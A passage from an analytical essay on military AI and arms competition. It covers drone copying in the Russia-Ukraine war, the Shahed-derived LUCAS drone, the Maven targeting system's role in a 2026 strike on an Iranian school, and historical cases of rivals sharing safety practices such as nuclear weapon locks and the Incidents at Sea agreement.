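| By assuming no scruples | 60% | 1.6 | 2.4 |

Between the first row and the second, the planner assumed, without any new information, that Southland felt the same temptation as his own side. If Southland's planners reason in the same way, both countries automate and get 2, although both wanted 4. Each can then point to the other's batteries as proof that its own suspicion was correct.

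Northland could make the same mistake even if it were certain that Southland preferred restraint. It might think there was a 40 per cent chance that Southland had misjudged Northland and would automate out of fear. That is above one third, so Northland should automate too. Reassurance therefore works only if each government believes both that the other is cautious and that the other trusts it.

Mirror-imaging can also lead to too much trust. If Northland's generals had never been tempted to automate, they might put the chance of their rival automating at 5 per cent and choose restraint. If the true chance were 50 per cent, restraint would have an expected payoff of 2, compared with 2.5 for automating. Dismissing the South African test site was the same kind of mistake on a larger scale.

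These conclusions depend on the numbers in the first table. If automating alone were worth 5 instead of 3, Northland would do better to automate whatever Southland did, and correcting its beliefs would change nothing. The Soviet leadership of 1971 may have been in that position. If it wanted germ weapons whether or not the Americans had them, inspecting Fort Detrick would not have stopped it. If a restrained country could defend itself well enough to get 1 instead of 0 against an automated rival, the line would move from one third to one half. Northland might manage this by keeping automated software ready to switch on in an emergency, but Southland could easily mistake that preparation for actual automation.

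The model also leaves out that real forces choose among many degrees of automation. They may automate the defence of a ship while keeping officers in charge of attacks on land. They also choose repeatedly, so they can start cautiously and see how the rival responds, if its response is observable. The model includes the chance of an accident in the payoffs instead of showing it separately, although governments may disagree about how large it is. Nobody has a reliable figure for *p*.

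Above all, the model treats each country as a single planner making an honest estimate. But in the Soviet delegation that visited the United States in 1991, some members had changed their minds, others had not, and some had careers that depended on the answer. Kalinin's summary then changed the findings before they reached the Kremlin.

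## Copying during war, and American copying of rivals

Soviet officers spent twenty years trying to match the work of American laboratories before they saw inside those laboratories in 1991. Armed forces at war learn about each other much faster, because soldiers see which enemy weapons are killing them and can often recover one that crashed or failed to explode.

Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* (2025) describes how Russia and Ukraine copy each other during the war. Both sides take captured drones apart, study videos of attacks and collect whatever the other side publishes. Russian forces monitor social media for tactical ideas, and Vladimir Putin has openly endorsed reverse engineering captured equipment. Engineers can reproduce hardware within weeks but learn much less about the software, because both sides encrypt it.

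War also weakens the resistance to reorganising that Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory treats as the main obstacle to copying. Between the wars, Britain's navy could use its carriers mostly as scouts for its battleships because no enemy was exploiting the mistake. In wartime, a battalion whose drones stop working under jamming loses soldiers the same week, so its commander has little reason to defend the old method.

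Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at CNA, estimated that the Russian and Ukrainian cycle of new drones and new defences takes between two weeks and three months, according to the think tank CEPA. The journalist David Kirichenko thought a few months was typical. Both estimates cover countering as well as copying.

### Who copied whom in Ukraine

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft that its pilot steers through a camera on the nose, usually straight into a target. Ukraine led in using these drones, and Russia followed. Most relied on a radio link, so both armies learned to jam the signal.

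*Russian Drone Warfare* (2025) reports that Russia was first to get round the jamming, by controlling FPV drones through fibre-optic cable. The drone unreels a thin glass thread that carries the pilot's commands to it and video back. Nobody can jam the thread, and the drone is also harder to detect, according to the Lowy Institute.

Russian units used these drones on a large scale to drive Ukrainian troops back in Russia's Kursk region, then moved to the front near Pokrovsk. In July 2025 a Ukrainian captain there, Ihor Matviyishyn, told The Moscow Times (2025) that Kyiv had set up no centralised production and that units were improvising. The Atlantic Council gives a more positive account of the same summer, in which Ukrainian start-ups moved quickly and the authorities approved more than 80 designs within months. Both accounts can be right, since approval of a design doesn't mean that units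 have received the drones. One Ukrainian unit has since fielded a version that reaches about 40 kilometres, so Ukraine has surpassed Russia in some respects with a weapon it copied.

Russia also had not fully switched to the drones it had invented. In autumn 2025, a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv observed that the Russian forces opposite it still relied largely on radio-controlled drones because they lacked trained operators, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

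Another answer to jamming is to let the drone finish the attack alone. Russia's Lancet, a drone that circles until it finds something to hit, uses a small commercial computer made by the American company Nvidia to recognise the target in the last part of the flight. Ukraine has used AI heavily to find targets. In 2024 its Avengers system was scanning drone video and marking about 12,000 Russian targets a week.

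It's hard to say that either side copied the other's AI, because both faced jamming, both could buy the same parts, and neither could easily read the other's code. Copying is therefore harder to see in the AI than in the rest of the exchange. Fiber-optic cable is easy to copy, and it also removes one of the main reasons for autonomy, because the pilot stays in control until impact.

Ukraine also led in organisation. In 2024 it made drones a separate branch of its armed forces, the Unmanned Systems Forces, and that December Russia's defence minister announced a Russian branch with almost the same name. Ukraine began a project called Drone Line in February 2025, and by that summer Russia's 2nd Combined Arms Army was trying out its own "Drone Line". The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) describes how the Russian version divided the ground beyond the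 front into zones by depth. In the zone between 5 and 10 kilometres out, 293 people, mostly from special forces, reconnaissance and artillery units, were to attack Ukrainian supply routes with 560 drones a day, only 111 of which used fibre-optic cable.

The shared name suggests copying, but on its own it would show only that the vocabulary was borrowed. The staffing and the daily allowance of drones show that the Russian army was reorganising people and supplies to suit the idea.

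In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Andriy Zagorodnyuk (2026), a former Ukrainian defence minister, revived the old Soviet phrase. He argued that the war now depended less on territory than on technological competition, and that Ukraine was driving a change in doctrine. He has an obvious interest in presenting Ukraine as important. But Marshall's office held that new organisation matters more than new technology, and by that standard the creation of drone branches is better evidence for his case than the drones themselves.

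### From the Shahed to the LUCAS

Iran's Shahed-136 is a propeller-driven drone with a triangular wing that flies hundreds of miles to a fixed target and explodes. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* traces how the design spread. Houthi forces in Yemen first used this class of drone in 2019, against Saudi Arabia. Russia received its first shipment in mid-August 2022, and Ukrainian forces recovered a wreck on 13 September. About two months later, a Russian delegation went to Iran to settle a $1.75 billion deal to build the drone in Russia, where it is called the Geran.

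Iran had itself copied the Shahed's engine from a German one. To depend less on foreign suppliers, a second Russian factory, at Izhevsk, fitted Chinese copies of the same German engine.

Russia soon changed most of what was inside the drone. The satellite-navigation antenna is the clearest example of how fast it did this. An antenna with four elements can cancel out jamming from three directions, and one with eight can cancel out jamming from seven.

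| In use on the Geran | Antenna | Made in |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4 elements | Iran |
| Mid-2023 | 4 elements | Russia |
| By January 2025 | 8 elements in a circle | China |
| March 2025 | 16 elements in two rings | China |
| June 2025 | 16 elements in a square | China |
| End of 2025 | 16 elements in three rows | Russia |

CSIS estimates that the Russian cycle takes weeks, citing a Geran that Ukrainian forces shot down on 15 October 2025, a week after its receiver was installed. But that week covers only the time from factory to battlefield. Designing a new antenna took longer, and new versions came two or three months apart in 2025. In 2024, Ukraine's interception rate rose from 77 per cent in February to 97 per cent in May, and an apparent Russian technical report blamed the layout of an eight-element antenna. The better layout it recommended was flying by January 2025, eight months later,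 which is slow for this war but very fast for any peacetime arms programme.

Most of these changes were meant to counter Ukrainian jamming, and Russian engineers often started with crude versions. In November 2023 a Geran appeared with a mobile-phone modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail. By the end of 2025 a tidier version was inside the body. Since the summer of 2025 many Gerans have also carried radios that pass signals from drone to drone, so an operator can steer one deep inside Ukraine and reach it by another route if a relay fails. This is a simple version of the rerouting that Chinese researchers want from a kill web.

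Other countries copied the Shahed's basic shape. China showed a similar drone, the Feilong-300D, at an air show in 2024. The Arizona company SpektreWorks makes the American version, the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, or LUCAS. According to Military Times' *CENTCOM launches new suicide drone attack force in Middle East* (2025), its developers worked from a damaged Shahed captured several years earlier. In December 2025 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced a task force with a squadron of the drones. An American official told TWZ (*U.S. Deploys Shahed-136 Clones To Middle East As A Warning To Iran*) that it was a way "to flip the script on Iran". American forces first used the drones in combat during the 2026 war, and the US described them as "modeled after" Iran's in an announcement quoted by The Jerusalem Post.

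This case of copying is unusually well documented because the United States announced it. It fits poorly with the simplest reading of Waltz, in which states imitate the leading power, because the United States has by far the most expensive armed forces in the world and copied Iran, a country under heavy sanctions. Waltz's reasoning still holds if states copy the most successful way of doing a particular job, whoever thought of it. Iran could not afford a modern air force, so it had more reason than the Pentagon to find a cheap way of hitting distant targets.

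The Shahed's low cost helps to explain why so many countries adopted the design, as Horowitz's theory would predict. The theory doesn't predict that the leading military power will adopt it quickly. The American squadron came more than three years after the wreck of September 2022, although it took only four months to form once Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered faster work on cheap drones.

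CSIS argues that the United States still can't match Russia at improving the drone. Russia has two factories working on competing versions and lets factory-floor workers change the design. American programmes usually rely on one main contractor, treat commercial parts as a risk, and require a formal proposal for each change to a weapon already in service. CSIS concedes that most of these rules have defensible reasons. The Americans have therefore copied an Iranian drone and used it in combat without copying the Russian production system that made it so troublesome for Ukraine.

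### Maven over Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, striking more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. To choose targets and plan strikes, American forces used the Maven Smart System, the successor to Project Maven, which the company Palantir builds. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes what the system had become:

1. It gathered enemy positions from radar signals, intercepted communications, and satellite and drone images, and put them on one map.
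2. It identified the friendly unit best placed to strike each target.
3. It proposed how to attack and with what weapon.
4. After a strike, it could go through the damage reports and produce a new list of targets within minutes.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said this replaced "eight or nine systems". Officers were supposed to review every target before anyone gave an order to fire.

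A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds, though people had longer than that for each one because many worked at once and some targets had been on file for years. The software still left the review as the slow step, so anyone in a hurry would be tempted to shorten it.

By the White House's count, American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, but the campaign did not bring victory. In July Admiral Brad Cooper, who led it, reportedly warned Washington that his list of targets was mostly exhausted, and in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Maven could identify which building to hit next, but not whether hitting it would help end the war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former American official, who thought leaders had mistaken speed and scale for military victory.

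### The dispute over the Minab school

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children, and Iranian state media gave higher figures. As of late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings, so the dispute over AI's role in the strike rests mostly on what unnamed officials have told reporters.

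Early reports blamed people for the mistaken strike on a school in Iran. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. The site had once belonged to a military base, so reviewers working from old information would have had little reason to doubt that it still did.

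According to later reports, the staff had also trusted the software too much. In September Chinese state television relayed the American press account of the Pentagon investigators' findings. Satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some of Cooper's staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) adds another cause, the Pentagon's cuts to staff who work on preventing civilian harm.

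A third version is harder to fit with the second. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to recheck the old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency". If that is right, haste explains more about the strike than misplaced trust does. Staff may have ignored warnings in one program while trusting another to catch anything serious, but only the unpublished inquiry could show this.

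In October David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed a human had made the final decision in the Minab strike. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) also cited a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. Both statements could be true, but neither establishes what went wrong, because an officer can approve a target without being able to check it.

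The error was most likely in the records long before anyone used AI, and the new way of working probably made it less likely to be caught. The officers expected the software to find stale entries, while the company expected its customer to do so. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. But better image recognition alone might not have helped at Minab, where the difficulty was knowing what the building was for. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can speed up this type of error. He added that armed forces don't get tools to prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

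### What Chinese and Russian writers took from Iran

China's defence ministry criticised the Americans less than two weeks after the war began. Its spokesman, Jiang Bin, said that giving algorithms power over life and death would erode ethical restraints, and that people must keep control of all such weapons, according to China Daily (2026).

PLA Daily was more admiring than the ministry. Liu reports in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* that in April the newspaper called the campaign a "turning point". The newspaper considered the war the first in which AI had played a part in the whole cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence to assessing results, and it urged the PLA to speed up its own work. The ministry was speaking to foreigners and the newspaper mainly to officers, which may explain much of the difference.

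Writers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science gave more specific lessons, which Breaking Defense has collected:

- **Speed.** Xu Fangming argued that the war had hastened a shift from "human-led linear killing" to kill webs that use AI.
- **Preparation.** Kuang Lasheng thought the American software was fast because it drew on years of spying, study of people's daily movements, and rehearsal. He warned that powerful algorithms were of little use with unreliable or outdated information.
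- **Defence.** Tian Kaiyuan and Wang Jianfei recommended spreading out command, keeping backup headquarters and attacking the networks that make advanced weapons effective. They also noted how Iran had used cheap drones to exhaust expensive interceptors.

Kuang's warning matches what American investigators reportedly found at Minab, but he treated bad data as a reason why strikes fail, and Breaking Defense's summary of his argument does not mention civilian deaths. Two writers at the PLA's National Defence University extended the lesson about networks to the places that keep them running, listing ports, pipelines, power stations and data centres as targets whose loss would weaken an enemy's forces. A think tank with ties to China's Ministry of State Security paid particular attention to commercial data centres, because armed forces increasingly run their AI there.

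The PLA writers mostly found that the Iran war confirmed what they already believed, and much of the Chinese work on this kind of targeting predates the war. Their conclusions should therefore carry a little less weight, since people who have argued for years that war is a contest between systems will tend to see one in any new war. Not everyone in the PLA put AI first. According to The Cipher Brief, one list of lessons on an official PLA account emphasized the enemy within, superior firepower and "blind faith in peace". Shen Dingli, a scholar in Shanghai, took it as a warning to trust nobody.

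None of this is doctrine yet. *Chinese Lessons from the US-Israel-Iran War in 2026* (Kumar, 2026) argues that earlier American wars in the Gulf changed the PLA, and that the 2003 invasion of Iraq led to its joint theatre commands. The PLA set up the commands in 2015 and 2016, more than twelve years after the invasion. If it responds to the Iran war at the same speed, the articles of April 2026 are a very early stage of its response.

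There is much less Russian evidence. Zvezda's *Bloomberg раскрыл роль ИИ в ударе США по школе в Иране* (2026), from the Russian defence ministry's television channel, reported the finding that excessive trust in AI may have contributed to the Minab strike. A news item about an American failure shows what the ministry was willing to tell Russians, but very little about what its officers learned.

### Do smaller wars feed a great-power race?

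Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that wars like these matter far beyond the countries fighting them. They include every war except those between great powers, so Ukraine and Iran both count. They argue that fighting speeds up the development and spread of military AI, which then feeds an arms race that makes a great-power war more likely. They call the first step "close to certain" and the second "genuinely open".

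For the first step, they point to the Lancet and Avengers, and to a network in which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange battlefield lessons, parts and workers. They cite an estimate that China supplies 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones. Lessons from the Shahed's use in Ukraine have shaped weapons that Iran later gave to the Houthis and Hezbollah.

This is strong evidence that war speeds up the development and spread of drones, but weaker evidence that it does the same for AI. Most of the quick exchanges in Ukraine involved antennas, cables, engines and modems, and companies everywhere were improving image recognition for civilian reasons. The wars probably did more to show armed forces how to use AI under fire, and to supply combat data, than to advance the technology.

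In the second step, Kempkey and colleagues express the chance of a great-power war as the rate of crises between great powers, times the chance that a crisis becomes a war, times a multiplier for the effect of smaller wars. A multiplier of 1 means no effect. For illustration, if there were a 10 per cent chance of a crisis in any year and a 2 per cent chance that it became a war, the yearly risk would be 0.2 per cent, and a multiplier of 1.5 would raise it to 0.3 per cent. They give no figure for the multiplier and say they are judging the direction of the effect, not its size.

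They suggest that racing could raise the risk of war. If AI seems to favour the attacker, each side may fear waiting. Faster weapons leave less time to think in a crisis. Arms races between countries that were already rivals, as the United States and China are, have also been associated with a higher chance of war.

One objection to fears of an AI arms race is that the new weapons may favour the defender, which should make war less attractive. In Ukraine, cheap drones have inflicted ruinous losses on massed tank attacks. Paul Scharre, an American specialist on military AI, argued in 2021 that "arms race" was the wrong term because AI is a general technology and military spending on it was growing too slowly. His point about spending now looks weaker, because the Belfer Center's figures imply growth of about a third every year from 2023 to 2028, although from a small base and partly on a forecast.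 Arms races also don't reliably cause wars, and much of the current investment may have little to do with any particular battlefield.

The Iran war supports the beginning of the second step, since PLA Daily used an American campaign to demand faster Chinese work on AI. LUCAS is firmer evidence that a great power will change its arsenal after watching a smaller war, though the Americans first used it against Iran and not against a great-power rival. But Xi told the PLA in 2017 to speed up intelligentization, and Hegseth announced his "AI-first" strategy a month before the attack on Iran, so both countries were already moving in this direction. Kempkey and colleagues are therefore right to be less confident about the second step. Budgets or purchase orders that rose after February 2026 and cited Iran as the reason would be better evidence for that step than newspaper commentaries.

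## How rivals have shared safety practices before

The arms race feared by Kempkey and colleagues would be less dangerous if armed forces copied each other's precautions as readily as they copy each other's drones. Enemies have occasionally shared precautions, and the best-known case concerns nuclear weapons.

### A lock worth telling the enemy about

By the early 1960s the United States had stationed thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, many of them for use by allied forces. A mutinous officer or a thief might have taken one, or an ally might have used one without American consent. American engineers therefore developed the permissive action link, a lock inside the weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters a code. Senior commanders hold the code, so the troops guarding the weapon can't use it on their own. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962)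 records President Kennedy's decision that June to buy these devices for all nuclear weapons under NATO commands, whether held by American or allied forces.

American officials wanted Soviet nuclear weapons to have locks too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could kill as many Americans as a deliberate one. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American locks in a public speech in Michigan, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. The Soviet Union later fitted coded locks of its own.

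The United States risked little by telling the Soviets how its nuclear weapon locks worked, because the locks' security depended on keeping the code secret. Suppose a lock takes a six-digit code and disables the weapon after ten wrong guesses. A thief who knows how the lock works but not the code has a one in 100,000 chance of opening it. The lock also does not make a warhead more powerful or a missile more accurate.

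Unlike Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons, the American idea of putting locks on nuclear weapons didn't require Moscow to trust Washington. A Soviet general who thought McNaughton was lying could still see that a lock would stop one of his own colonels from starting a war.

### Why Washington helped some rivals and not others

The United States didn't always share nuclear safety and security technology with its rivals. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared several of these decisions. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, Ding explains them by how complex the technology is and how far the two sides trust each other.

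| Recipient | What it needed | Ties between specialists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1960s | The idea of a coded lock | Some | Washington shared it |
| Russia, 1990s | Systems for guarding nuclear weapons and materials | Close | Washington gave extensive help |
| China, 1990s | Modern locks | Recent and fragile | Washington declined |
| Pakistan, after 2001 | Modern locks | Few | Washington helped with guarding, but not with these locks |

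An engineer who hears that a lock can block a weapon's firing circuit can work out a simple version alone. Modern locks are harder because designers build them deep into the warhead, where a thief can't reach them without wrecking the warhead. Much of the skill this takes is hard to write down, so specialists from one country have to teach it by working with specialists from the other. Visiting specialists then learn how their hosts' warheads arm themselves, and the hosts learn how the visitors think about warhead design, so each side has to trust the other with information it would normally keep secret.

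RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) puts more weight on contacts made beforehand. These helped sharing with the Soviet Union, and their absence hindered sharing with China and Pakistan, although other circumstances tended to favour it. But not every kind of contact leads to sharing. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that Americans and Chinese began working together on nuclear science, power and civil safety soon after the political opening of the early 1970s. After two decades of this cooperation, the United States had still not shared warhead locks with China.

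Four decisions by one government are too few to settle whether Ding's theory is right. Russia in the 1990s was poor and hardly an enemy, so better relations alone might explain why sharing with it succeeded. American law on nuclear secrets also limited what officials could offer. The comparison between the Soviet Union and China is more persuasive, because hostility alone can't explain it. The United States described a simple lock to the Soviet Union, its most dangerous enemy, just after the worst crisis of the Cold War, and withheld a complicated one from China thirty years later, when relations were far better.

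### Rules for two navies

The American and Soviet navies shared a safety practice that involved no technology. During the 1960s, Soviet trawlers full of listening equipment harassed American aircraft carriers, and the two navies' warships played chicken and sometimes rubbed hulls. Washington proposed talks in March 1968, and Moscow accepted in November 1970. Smith writes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that naval staffs needed only two nine-day sessions because they kept the discussion practical and out of politics. The two sides signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

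FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, lists what the agreement required:

- Ships must avoid collisions, stay out of the other navy's formations, and keep a safe distance when they are spying on it.
- Nobody may simulate an attack on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights at their bridges.
- Crews must use accepted international signals when they manoeuvre close together.
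- Each side should normally give three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft.
- Naval attachés pass on information about incidents, and delegations meet every year to review them.

The navies later used a table of standard signals. One code means "I am preparing to conduct missile exercises", and another means that the crew received a signal but did not understand it, according to FAS's *Incidents at Sea* (2009).

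At the first review, in 1973, Vice Admiral Blackie Weinel told the American delegation to take no interest in secrets and to accept that the Russians might be right. The trust that followed was partly due to luck. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) recounts that the airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage and that Weinel, for reasons he never understood, falsely told Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev that the Americans hadn't finished searching it. Alekseyev then praised Weinel's honesty around Washington. At the meeting, the two sides extended the rules to merchant ships.

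The arrangement survived much worse moments. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans counted eight violations against one of their ships in the Barents Sea, and the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the review existed to deal with violations. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) reports that the delegation went to Moscow on schedule but refused the usual lavish entertainment. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, Soviet ships harassed the vessels searching for the wreckage. The Americans protested through the agreement's procedure, and the harassment stopped.

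The rules changed American conduct as well. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1983 that Soviet officers had complained about how American aircraft joined up with their bombers, and that the Americans had changed their procedures. In 1985 he said incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Most of the evidence, like Lehman's statements, comes from the American side. McKinney (2019), reviewing Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea*, notes that Winkler spoke to nearly everyone important on the American side and used almost no Russian sources. Better relations in the early 1970s may also explain some of the decline, though not why the procedure worked in 1983.

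Soviet admirals had reasons of their own to cooperate. McKinney thinks they feared that their young, inexperienced officers might start a superpower confrontation. A member of the American delegation thought the Soviet navy also liked having a direct relationship with the US Navy, which set it apart from the other Soviet services. In 1980 its officers kept reminding the Americans that it wasn't the navy that had invaded Afghanistan.

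The agreement covered only the high seas, and in 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships that were asserting a right of passage close to the Crimean coast. In 2016, Russian attack aircraft flew very low over an American destroyer in the Baltic. The American and Russian navies still held their review in Moscow in July 2018, according to the U.S. Navy (2018).

China and the United States have had much less success. A 1998 agreement gave them a "consultation mechanism" for safety at sea, but when Chinese ships harassed an American surveillance vessel in 2009, the two governments could not agree on what had happened.

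### When a precaution crosses

The locks and the naval rules suggest three conditions for sharing a safety practice with an enemy:

1. The rival can see the practice or understand it from an explanation. Otherwise specialists have to work side by side, which requires the trust that China and the United States lacked in the 1990s.
2. Sharing the practice doesn't show the rival how to defeat the weapon. Knowing about a lock doesn't reveal the code, and a promise not to simulate attacks says nothing about how a ship defends itself.
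3. The rival wants the practice for its own reasons. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear work. Some of the scholars in Hatz's review conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance.

Some safety practices benefit a country whatever its rival does, while others depend on the rival's behavior. A code lock protects its owner even if the enemy has none, so nobody needs to check that the enemy has kept a promise. In the earlier calculation, Northland benefited from relying on officers only if Southland was likely to do the same. The naval rules fall between these two cases. A captain gains little from following them if the other captain keeps ramming him, but he notices violations at once, and his navy can complain that week.

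Here is how four kinds of precaution for military AI compare:

| Practice | Can a rival see or understand it? | Does sharing it expose a weakness? | Does a rival want it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing methods | Yes, in outline | The methods, slightly; the results, badly | Yes |
| Limits on autonomy | Easy to explain, hard to see | Often | Only some of them |
| Incident hotline | Yes | Slightly | Yes |
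| Failure reports | Yes | Often | Keen to receive them, reluctant to send them |

**Testing methods** are the most like the simple lock of the four. The Chinese specialists whom Bresnick studied already worried that their tests were inadequate, so they would not need persuading. A shared checklist that any competent laboratory could follow might include testing a target-recognition program in bad weather, against decoys and without satellite navigation, recording its errors separately for each condition, and repeating every test after each software update.

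Rivals can share how they test their systems but not how the systems scored, much as Washington described its nuclear weapon locks but kept the codes secret. If a report shows that a program recognises 92 per cent of missile launchers in the open but 55 per cent under netting, an enemy who reads it will put its launchers under netting. The PLA's interest in "counter-AI warfare" makes this a practical danger. Sharing test methods would still not pass on all of the skill, because armed forces learn which tests catch bad systems by having fielded bad systems.

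Limits on autonomy are harder to verify and can be riskier to disclose. A government can state a limit in one sentence, as Biden and Xi did in 2024 when they agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But a foreign observer can't tell whether a missile battery's software waits for an officer's approval before firing. Announcing a limit may also help an enemy. If a drone always turns for home when it loses its radio link, the enemy can jam the link. If an officer has to approve every shot, the enemy may send more targets than one officer can judge.

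Some limits would appeal to any commander, such as software that stops a drone from attacking outside a set area or after a set time, because his own troops may be just beyond those limits. These limits resemble locks, and the idea could spread without a treaty. Keeping an officer in charge of fast defensive fire is more like Northland's restraint, and describing it won't persuade a rival who fears being slower.

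The naval rules could be a model for regulating what autonomous machines do near other people's forces instead of how they decide. Sailors can see a robot boat rush at their ship without knowing how it was programmed. In 1972 the Soviet Union wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, but the Americans insisted on general rules of good conduct. The historian Richard Moss noted in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute that the dispute was still unresolved 45 years later, and that radar, satellite navigation and cameras had made distances easy to measure and violations easy to record. Autonomous machines strengthen the Soviet case, because it is easier to program a boat to stay 500 metres away from a foreign warship than to use "the greatest caution and prudence", which the software would have to interpret.

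**Incident hotlines** easily meet all three conditions, and China and the United States have agreed to set one up. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. The White House version uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

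Neither announcement defined an incident, and the 1998 consultation mechanism shows that a channel achieves little by itself. The Americans could tell the Soviets to stop in 1983 because both had signed a list of things that ships must not do. Callers on the AI channel have no such list to cite. The 1972 negotiators also gave the work to naval attachés, who knew what a dangerous manoeuvre looked like, and Winkler regards that as essential to the agreement's survival. If diplomats run an AI channel, they would need engineers available to advise them.

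**Failure reports** resemble the annual reviews, but the two navies discussed events that both had witnessed, so neither had to confess anything. Most failures of military AI happen where no rival can see them, on a test range or inside a headquarters. The Pentagon kept its findings on the Minab school strike from Americans for months, and it is unlikely to give Beijing a franker account. An army also gains more from reading its enemy's reports than from sending its own, so each would prefer the other to go first.

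A workable exchange would probably begin with reports of encounters between the two forces, such as a drone that strayed too close to a ship. It might later include old failures described by type, for example "the system mistook civilian lorries for launchers after a software update", without the system's name or error rate. China and the United States both know something about incident reporting. RAND notes that all three of China's AI regulations require some form of it, and thinks Washington could learn from how it has worked in practice.

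### Two objections

Critics of the comparison with nuclear weapons argue that AI is much easier to hide. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors distinguished a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable measurement can show that a program will always wait for a human order. Researchers trying to reverse-engineer AI models haven't reached conclusions that all experts would accept, and an owner could change the software the day after an inspection.

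This objection is strong against a treaty limiting autonomy but weak against sharing safety measures like warhead locks. American inspectors never examined the locks on Soviet warheads in the 1960s, and the exchange was still worthwhile. The naval agreement didn't limit what either navy could build, so there was nothing to hide. Fujimoto and Benz themselves recommend confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. Concealment matters only when one side's restraint depends on the other's, which is unfortunately the case for some of the most important decisions about human control.

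The other objection is that safety methods can make weapons better. RAND gives three examples from civilian AI. Developers can train a model on people's ratings to make it follow either democratic values or Communist Party doctrine. They can also use a test of whether a model can help hackers to train models that do. Research into how models work inside has in a few cases led to more efficient designs, which would help Chinese companies that can't buy the best chips.

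Safety improvements are harder for rivals to share when they also make a weapon more effective. A lock makes a warhead safer without making it more destructive, but a targeting program that is less likely to mistake a school for a barracks is also better at finding barracks.

One reply is that Chinese researchers will find most of these methods themselves. RAND accepts this but argues that even a lead of a few months might matter if AI research speeds up. A better reply is to choose what to share. RAND favors sharing risk-management rules, warning thresholds and incident reports over technical work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) is more open to technical cooperation and considers verification methods and shared protocols suitable. It warns, however, that tests for dangerous capabilities in chemistry, biology or nuclear physics could leak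 sensitive information.

Choosing carefully doesn't remove the danger that a country will use a weapon more because it is safer. American officials withheld the locks from Pakistan partly because they feared that a government with firmer control over its warheads would keep them closer to launch. If an army has 100 autonomous weapons, each with a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident in a year, it should expect two accidents a year. If a rival's advice halves that chance and the army, reassured, fields 300, it should expect three.

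But if the army would have fielded 300 anyway, the advice cuts expected accidents from six to three. The case for sharing is therefore strongest for weapons a rival is already buying in large numbers, and weakest for those it is holding back because it doesn't trust them.

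## Whether human control over military AI is spreading

Governments find it easier to promise human control over military AI than to prove it, because foreigners can't inspect the software in a missile battery. A country may take different positions at different levels. Its president may promise that people will always decide, while its diplomats oppose a treaty, its defence ministry enforces detailed rules, and its drone crews let the software choose when they lose the radio link. The United States, China and Russia each mix strict and loose positions, and the American mix has changed a good deal since 2023.

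### What the American directive requires

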